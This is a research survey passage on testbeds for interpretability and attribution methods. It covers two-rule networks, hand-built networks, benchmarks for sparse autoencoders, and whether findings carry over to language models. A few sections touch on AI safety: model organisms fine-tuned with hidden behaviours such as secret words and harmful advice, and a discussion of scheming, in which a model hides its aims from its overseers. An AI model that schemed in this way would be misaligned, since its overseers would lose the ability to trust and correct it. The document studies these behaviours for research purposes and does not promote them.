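A network's own rule can differ much more from the labelling rule. Every accepted training string in the parentheses data was nested, yet about two thirds of the one-layer networks learned EQUAL-COUNT. A researcher who took NESTED as the right answer for those networks would mark a method wrong when it correctly identified EQUAL-COUNT.

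Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, make this argument about attribution methods in general. Many benchmarks use synthetic data in which certain features determine the label, and count a method as right if it gives those features high scores. But a network may use other features because of underspecification, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that answers derived from the data are trustworthy only for networks built to match the data.

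One of their own experiments with trained networks illustrates the difficulty. They placed shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, with every combination equally common, so the background carried no information about the label. Three attribution methods put 94% to 96% of their scores on the foreground object for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. If the transformer ignores the background, as the data would suggest, then the methods work less well on transformers. But the transformer may use the background to some extent, in which case the scores are correct. Lee and colleagues suspect something like this, because a transformer can draw on any part of an image from the start.

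One response is to measure what the network uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, separate the truth about the data from the truth about the model and build their answer key from the model. They start with computer-generated birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. To find the importance of part $j$, they remove it and record the change in the network's output:

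$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

where $S_j$ is the set of pixels that make up the part. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network doesn't respond to the removal as something unfamiliar.

They applied this idea to silhouettes of the birds, to sequences of distances from a bird's centre to each point on its outline, and to tables with three numerical features. They then compared nine attribution methods with the measured effects, using a similarity score on which 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.38 on silhouettes, 0.52 on outlines and 0.98 on tables. The network for outlines was much less accurate than the others, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that the key is still valid, because it describes what the network does whether or not its answers are right.

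The score of 0.98 needs careful interpretation because the answer key and the winning method measure almost the same quantity. For the tables' answer key, the researchers measured a feature's importance by lowering its value by one step, a hundredth of its range. The winning method, the plain gradient, is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.64, but it measures a different quantity because it compares the input with one in which every feature is zero.

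Removing one part at a time can also miss redundancy. If a network can recognize a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an importance of zero in the answer key. A two-rule answer key avoids these choices because the label a network gives to "))((" doesn't depend on how anyone defines importance.

### Building the mechanism in

The other response is to build a network whose mechanism is known in advance. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. The researcher knows which part of the network performs each step of the program, and each neuron has a single function. Ordinary training produces very different weights, so a method that works on Tracr's networks may fail on trained ones.

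Researchers can get more natural weights by training a network to use a mechanism they choose. They write the intended steps as a program, assign each step to a part of the network, and train the network to match the program even when they change the result of a step. Suppose the program adds three numbers by computing $a + b$ and then adding $c$. The researchers run the network on (5, 1, 7) and save the activity of the part assigned to $a + b$. They then insert this activity while the network processes (2, 3, 4). With 5 + 1 in place of 2 + 3, the program would compute 6 + 4 = 10, so training penalizes the network for any other answer.

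Networks trained this way sometimes also used parts that had no assigned step. A stricter version of the training also swaps the activity of those parts and penalizes the network if its answer changes.

One benchmark uses the stricter version to train several circuits into the same transformer, some of them sharing a layer. Its builders hoped to get neurons that do several unrelated jobs, as in ordinary networks. One of the tasks is to recognize nested parentheses, with separate steps for the two conditions in NESTED. A quarter of the training strings have equal numbers of both symbols but aren't nested. These strings are included to rule out EQUAL-COUNT, whereas the designer of a two-rule testbed would hold them back so that the training data fits both rules.

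Training a network to use a mechanism gives less certainty that the mechanism is there than writing the weights directly. The builders hadn't yet checked whether any neurons in the shared layers had several functions. They also recognized that a method might fail to find the intended circuit either because the method was flawed or because training hadn't installed the circuit.

XAI-Units avoids this uncertainty by using very simple networks. Each of its hand-built networks for tabular data performs one kind of operation, such as a logical AND, or a sum in which one feature determines how much another counts. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives some of the methods' average errors over five runs, and lower is better. (The last row uses a different measure of error from the others.)

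| What the network has to do | Attribution method | Error on hand-built networks | Error on trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let one feature change another's weight | Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| Let one feature cancel another | Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Let one feature cancel another | Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Compute a logical OR | Input times gradient | 3.287 | 0.066 |
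| Ignore irrelevant features | DeepLIFT | 62.9 | 0.002 |

In the first row, hand-building makes the result easier to interpret. Integrated Gradients is exactly right on the hand-built network, so its error on the trained networks may come from the networks themselves, which had learned the task imperfectly.

The two rows on cancellation show that results from a hand-built network can differ from those on trained networks. In the hand-built network, cancelling a feature pushes some internal units to zero. Their gradient is then also zero, so methods based on gradients assign no importance to either feature. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, which makes this less of a problem. Judging by the hand-built network alone, a researcher would strongly prefer Shapley value sampling, which tests many combinations of inputs. On the trained networks,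 the two approaches do about equally well.

But an artificial network can also expose a fault that doesn't show up in realistic ones. In the last row, some features add the same amount to every class's score, so they can't affect the network's final probabilities and their correct attribution is zero. DeepLIFT's very large error on the hand-built network led Lee and colleagues to a mistake in a widely used software library, which applied one of the method's steps at the wrong point. After they corrected it, the error fell to zero. On the trained networks, the faulty version had an error of only 0.002, which would have given them no reason to look for a mistake.

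### Checking the scoring itself

Even when the right answer is known, a badly designed score can fail to reward it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) looked for this problem in a standard set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues used this tool to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so researchers compare autoencoders by indirect scores.

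Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activity made from 16,384 known directions. The autoencoders covered five designs and seven levels of sparsity, and each had room for 4,096 directions. He also built a perfect autoencoder from 4,096 of the true directions. A sound score should rank the perfect autoencoder first and should tend to rise with the accuracy of the others.

One of the scores, spurious correlation removal, starts with a two-rule dataset. The benchmark trains a simple classifier on examples in which two concepts always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then deletes the autoencoder's directions most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. At the standard setting of ten deleted directions, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the benchmark deleted 500 directions, better autoencoders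 tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64.

A second score, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether deleting directions harms the classifier for one class more than the classifiers for related classes. At the standard setting, its correlation with the truth was −0.03.

Sparse probing, which tests whether a few directions are enough to classify examples, did much better. With 16 directions, its correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 on tasks where the autoencoder had learned at least some of the relevant directions. But on the simplest of these tasks, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 99%, even though some had recovered the true directions considerably better than others.

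Chanin's tests on a real language model were consistent with these results. When he ran the benchmarks five times on the same autoencoder, the targeted probe perturbation score varied by 23% of its average at one common setting. A version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five varied by 0.2%. With 500 directions deleted, the two unreliable scores also fell with more autoencoder training.

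Failing Chanin's test is stronger evidence against a score than passing is in its favour. The test's artificial activity is a sum of directions from a dictionary, exactly as sparse autoencoders assume, so a score that fails even there is hard to defend. A score that passes could still be misleading on real models if they store some information in another way, and Chanin doesn't claim that sparse probing is correct for real models.

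The same check would be useful in a two-rule testbed. A researcher who uses ablation to score claims about mechanisms could include a hand-built NESTED network, submit the correct description of it, and see whether that description gets full marks. If it doesn't, she should fix the scoring before using it to evaluate any method.

The designs can be combined in this way because each one gives certainty about something different.

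| Design | What the researcher knows for certain | What determines the mechanism | What failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules that fit the same data | The data, and the network's labels where the rules differ | Training | A method names the wrong rule, or names a rule when the network follows neither |
| Planted feature | The altered data, and how often the feature changes the output | Training, on data that favours the planted feature | A method misses a feature that the network uses |
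| Hidden labelling rule | The rule behind the labels, and how often the network matches it | Training | A method works only when someone already suspects the rule |
| Hand-built network | The mechanism, fully if the researcher writes the weights and partly if she trains it in | The researcher | A method misdescribes a known computation, or its software contains a mistake |

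## When results on small networks carry over to real models

A testbed may not measure what its designer intended, and even if it does, its results may not hold for other networks. If a method recognizes NESTED networks only by their number of layers, the result has the first problem, and there is no point in asking how the method would do on a language model. Researchers can check for this problem inside the testbed with baselines, untrained networks and a search for third rules.

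Experiments in the testbed can't establish whether a result carries over to real models. That depends on how small classifiers differ from the models people want to understand, and some of those differences make transfer more likely and others less.

### How each difference biases a result

The designer of a testbed knows the candidate rules in advance, but with a large model, somebody has to think of the rule first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable structure is harder to identify when nobody knows how a model might behave out of distribution. A two-rule test doesn't measure whether someone can think of the rule, so it makes a method look more useful than it would be in practice.

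Most studies also use only one or two tasks. This too usually makes a method look better than it is, because its developers keep adjusting it until it works on those tasks. Some findings may hold only for the parentheses task. For example, the reversal that Li and colleagues saw when they ablated heads in the parentheses networks didn't recur in the question-formation models. *Position* describes the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers often study models whose training data is at least 90% English, then present the results as facts about language models in general.

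Most neurons in a large model seem to serve several unrelated functions, while a small network trained on parentheses has much less to represent. Tests on the small network therefore favor methods that examine neurons or attention heads one at a time, and Li and colleagues expect single heads to matter less as models grow. The same tests put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage, because these are designed to separate overlapping features and a small network may have few of them.

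Small networks that have finished learning often follow one rule almost completely, so an analyst only has to identify which one. Language models may instead apply what they learn to new inputs to varying degrees. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The shift in their views weakened as the questions moved further from the training topics, though it still affected results on a separate test of gender bias. A method that can tell whether a network follows NESTED or EQUAL-COUNT may be unable to estimate how far such a shift extends, so testing it on clear-cut rules can also overstate how useful it is for language models.

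The small classifiers also differ from most language models in how they learn a rule, because they start from random weights. Companies usually give a language model new behaviours by fine-tuning it, or training an already capable model further on narrower data. Results on the small classifiers could therefore understate or overstate how well a method works on a language model. Fine-tuning gives the analyst an earlier version of the model for comparison, which she doesn't have in a parentheses test. But the new rule may be a slight adjustment to mechanisms the model already had, which would be harder to find from the final weights alone.

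The testbeds also rely on different seeds producing different rules, but differences between seeds may shrink as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared Pythia language models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each pair of seeds, they measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed, averaged over 4,662 tokens of text.

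The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They grew apart between about step 256 and step 2,000, when they began to use context, although all were getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again. The smallest models ended training about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

Small networks therefore probably overstate how much two large models would differ on ordinary text. On rare tokens, however, the models ended up less alike than they had been before training. A disagreement set may resemble rare tokens more than ordinary text, because training gives a network little guidance on rare tokens or disagreement sets. The largest model in the comparison is also tiny by current standards.

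If large models implement a rule more uniformly across seeds, a sign of the rule in one model is more likely to hold in another. But less variation between seeds would also make it harder to find models that follow each rule, which an analyst needs to learn such a sign from a population. A developer who trains only one large model has no population to learn from.

It isn't always clear what should carry over between models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks what it means to say that two circuits in different models "do the same thing". *Position* cites a study of circuits across model sizes and stages of training, in which the overall mechanisms stayed consistent but the neurons involved kept changing. A claim that a network tracks nesting is therefore more likely to transfer than a claim about a particular neuron.

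### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Most of these differences make the small-network test easier than the real task, so a method that fails the test will probably fail on real models too. A method that passes may depend on the conditions that make the test easier, so it could still fail on real models.

Suppose a researcher gives a method a 30% chance of working on large models. She thinks it has a 95% chance of passing the small-network test if it works on large models, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. A pass then raises her estimate only to 40%, but a failure lowers it to 5%.

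The asymmetry depends on those two percentages. If the test is hard enough that only 10% of methods that fail on large models would pass, a pass raises her estimate to 80%. A designer can make success more informative by hiding the rules or including networks that follow neither rule, as long as good methods still pass.

The more serious objection to the other percentage is that some methods need things that only larger models have. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a method called Patchscope, which turns a pattern of internal activity into words. They inserted the pattern into a prompt whose examples each map a token to itself, then looked at which token the model predicted next. This requires a model that has a vocabulary and can follow the examples in a prompt. A parentheses classifier has only two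 possible outputs, so Patchscope can't work on it, but that isn't evidence against the method.

A small-network test has little or no value for a method like this. In the invented example, if the method would pass only 60% of the time even when it works on large models, neither a pass nor a fail should change the researcher's estimate. But the developer of any method that fails can claim afterwards that it needs a larger network. The claim is more credible if the developer says before the test what the small network lacks, because someone can then add that feature to a larger testbed and check.

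A success on a small network can still show that a suspected cause is able to produce an effect. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a two-layer network's activity for in-distribution inputs, then gradually rotated and rescaled the input distribution. The autoencoder's explanations became steadily less faithful, while a version that adapted to the new inputs stayed accurate. The researchers then moved on to language models, since the small network could show only that such a shift can cause the problem.

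### Planted behaviours that are too easy to find

Researchers can make a testbed more realistic by fine-tuning a language model to show a chosen behaviour, as they do with model organisms. Minder and colleagues found that this can make the behaviour far too easy to detect. They examined 33 such models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six played a guessing game in which they kept a word secret. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

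The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in their activity at each of the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the difference revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model fine-tuned to prefer cats, applying Patchscope to the difference produced "cat" and "kitty". They also added the difference to a model's activity while it was generating text. When asked for a joke, a model fine-tuned to repeat false claims about baking then gave a method for making a cake.

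An agent built on GPT-5 used these results to guess the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. When it could also send five prompts to the two versions, it identified the general purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the activity differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent earned a high grade for identifying specific details on 30% of the models, and the second on 1%.

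A method that finds the behaviour in one of these models might therefore miss a behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training. When Minder and colleagues examined models with broad chat training, they found few traces or none. They could still easily detect narrow fine-tuning when they compared the final model with a version from before its chat training, even though that difference included the effects of both the chat training and the fine-tuning.

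Their explanation is overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples for a model share a theme, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of a model's activity that lay along the difference with the original model's activity. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. The loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, as one would expect if constantly representing the theme made their predictions worse there. The result for the third was unclear.

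They tried three remedies:

- Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data worked best. One ordinary example for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers, no agent's average grade rose above the level for naming the general topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably Llama 3.2 1B.
- Using fewer fine-tuning examples weakened the traces too, but again the models learned the facts less well.
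- Suppressing chosen concepts inside the model during fine-tuning helped only a little.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour. They also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave other artifacts that they didn't find.

A two-rule design should avoid part of this problem. If a researcher fine-tunes many copies of a language model on the same agreement set, every copy will carry traces of the same data. An analyst could probably tell that the data was about parentheses, but she couldn't work out from that which copies had learned NESTED.

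### Predicting a language model's errors

Huang and colleagues tested whether knowing a mechanism helps predict errors in the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of five tasks, they changed the prompts in two ways that shouldn't affect the right answer but did lower the model's accuracy. One task was to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Changing the currency format, for instance from a dollar sign to a lira sign, reduced accuracy from 96% to 91%.

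Earlier research had worked out the main steps of each mechanism, at least in part. For prices, one step is to check whether the price is above the lower bound. Huang and colleagues located the activity that carries the result of each step, then used it in a method they call counterfactual simulation. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the activity that carries the intermediate result.
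2. Insert this activity while the model processes a different prompt, one that it normally answers correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the same answer as it gave to the new prompt.
4. Repeat this with several other prompts that it answers correctly.

If the answers usually match, the model probably used the known mechanism on the new prompt, and its answer is likely to be right. Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence and with probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity to recognize correct answers. The table shows the results for the price task, where guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

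| Predictor of correct answers | AUROC, original format | AUROC, changed currency format |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the activity that carries the steps | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

On the original prompts, the probes did better than counterfactual simulation, so a researcher who tested only on those prompts would have chosen the wrong method. In this case, checking whether the mechanism still produced the answer helped a lot, while knowing where the mechanism was did not help the second probe much.

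Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It did less well when the researchers knew less about the mechanism. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, they knew little beyond how the model handles the format, and on the original questions the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor (0.810 against 0.785).

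Some activity in the early layers strongly affected the answer but was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these early results easily, whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

This is encouraging evidence that understanding mechanisms can be useful in a real model, but somebody had to propose the mechanism first. The task is also easier than the two-rule test in one respect, because Huang and colleagues ran the model on the changed prompts, while the analyst in a two-rule test never sees the disagreement set. Their method can flag a likely error once an unusual prompt arrives, but it can't identify in advance which kinds of prompt will cause errors. *Inside-Out* proposes a similar use of circuits in vision transformers, to choose a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards without labelled data.

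### Testing explanations under a controlled shift

*Position* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as a scientific hypothesis and use it to predict when a model will generalize and when it will fail. An explanation checked only on the inputs that led to it can be convincing but wrong. The paper cites Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that neurons in BERT seemed to encode simple concepts partly because each dataset covered a narrow range of text. Dombrowski and colleagues found that tiny changes to an input could alter an attribution method's explanation arbitrarily while leaving the network's output almost the same.

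Chrysostomou and Aletras found that common measures of faithfulness can be misleading on inputs outside the training distribution. *Position* therefore recommends including random explanations as a baseline.

In a two-rule testbed, the disagreement set already provides the controlled shift. For a language model, a researcher has to construct a shift that breaks the suspected shortcut and leaves the proposed mechanism intact. It is hard to verify that the mechanism is intact. In the parentheses networks, some sign-matching heads changed what they attended to on the disagreement set. If a prediction fails, the explanation may have been wrong, or the shift may have changed the mechanism, and the researcher needs further evidence to tell which.

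*Position* also describes research on memorization in which earlier checkpoints of a large model were better predictors of what it would finally memorize than smaller, fully trained models were. The same may not be true of rules, but it would be worth testing a method on a partly trained version of the large model as well as on a small network.

### Do rule preferences say anything about scheming?

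Testbed results about the networks themselves, such as which rule they tend to learn, are probably less likely to carry over than results about methods. *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization* is a research agenda for finding out which policies language models learn by default when several achieve a similar loss. An exchange that followed it in late 2025 was about the gap between small networks' tendency to learn one rule over another and the traits that people worry about in language models.

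One concern is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people who oversee it. Rewarding good behaviour can't easily remove scheming, because a scheming model may behave well throughout training. A natural tendency to learn aligned policies has been suggested as a possible fallback.

A commenter doubted that existing research on inductive bias (a learning system's tendency to favour some solutions over others) could help much because, as they understood it, the research deals with a much lower level of description than scheming. They asked whether the author meant the idea as a metaphor or believed that a trait like scheming could be expressed in low-level terms.

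The author agreed about the difference in level and said they try to avoid the term for this reason. They would rather measure the tendencies of language models directly, for example by training a model on narrow data and testing it for a broader trait. They still expect a theory of such traits to be consistent with theories of simpler cases. They suggested that one connection may be that a model learns a policy more easily if it already has circuits it can reuse.

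The parentheses results support the commenter's caution. Different measures of simplicity rank NESTED and EQUAL-COUNT in opposite orders, and adding a second layer changed which rule most networks leaned toward. A preference that changes this easily is a poor basis for predictions about scheming. The suggestion about reusing existing circuits is more promising, but testing it requires a pretrained model because networks that start from random weights have no circuits to reuse.

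### Checks a designer can run

A designer can get some evidence about transfer by changing the testbed one step at a time. She should settle on the method and its thresholds before each change.

The first change is to repeat the test with a very different pair of rules, such as two parities. The definition of a hierarchical head doesn't apply to parities, so she would be testing the general recipe behind it, which is to take a quantity needed to compute only one of the rules and look for heads that track it on in-distribution inputs. If the recipe fails on parities, she should limit her claims to rules like NESTED.

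She can also vary the size of the networks. The parentheses networks had at most about 153,000 parameters and the question-formation models had about 19 million, but they were trained on different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Training networks of four or five sizes on the same task would show whether the method's AUROC holds steady or falls as size increases. If the larger networks nearly all learn the same rule, she can add near-miss strings to get a more even split between the two rules, using the same strings for every network of a given size. A steady score over a hundredfold increase in size would be reasonable evidence about networks somewhat larger still, but weak evidence about a model a million times larger.

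A third check is to add irrelevant features. Padding each string with meaningless symbols may not work, because the network may learn to ignore them, leaving its neurons with no more to represent than before. She is more likely to get neurons that each represent several features if she trains each network on many tasks at once, such as the two-rule task and 50 unrelated parities, with a marker showing which task each input belongs to. She then needs to confirm that the networks still label in-distribution strings correctly and that both rules still occur among them.

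The most demanding check is to fine-tune a pretrained language model on data that fits both rules. For example, a researcher could use templates and fixed word lists to write sentences about animals in the past tense, which the model should accept, and sentences about machines in the present tense, which it should reject. The disagreement set would contain animals in the present tense and machines in the past. In earlier work, 100 copies of BERT behaved very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, which suggests that seeds can still matter in a pretrained model. The researcher should mix ordinary text into the training data to weaken the traces of fine-tuning, and give the analyst the original model, since a developer would have it too. She could then also test methods such as Patchscope.

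If almost every copy learns the rule about animals, she needs another way to change how many copies learn each rule. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a way to change how a fine-tuned language model generalizes without changing its training data. Researchers used it to train models to write insecure code without the wider misbehaviour that can follow from such training, and to make models less sensitive to misleading cues. She could try weakening the concept of animals this way during fine-tuning, but she would have to do so equally in every copy. Otherwise, a method could pass the test by detecting the weakened concept instead of the rule.
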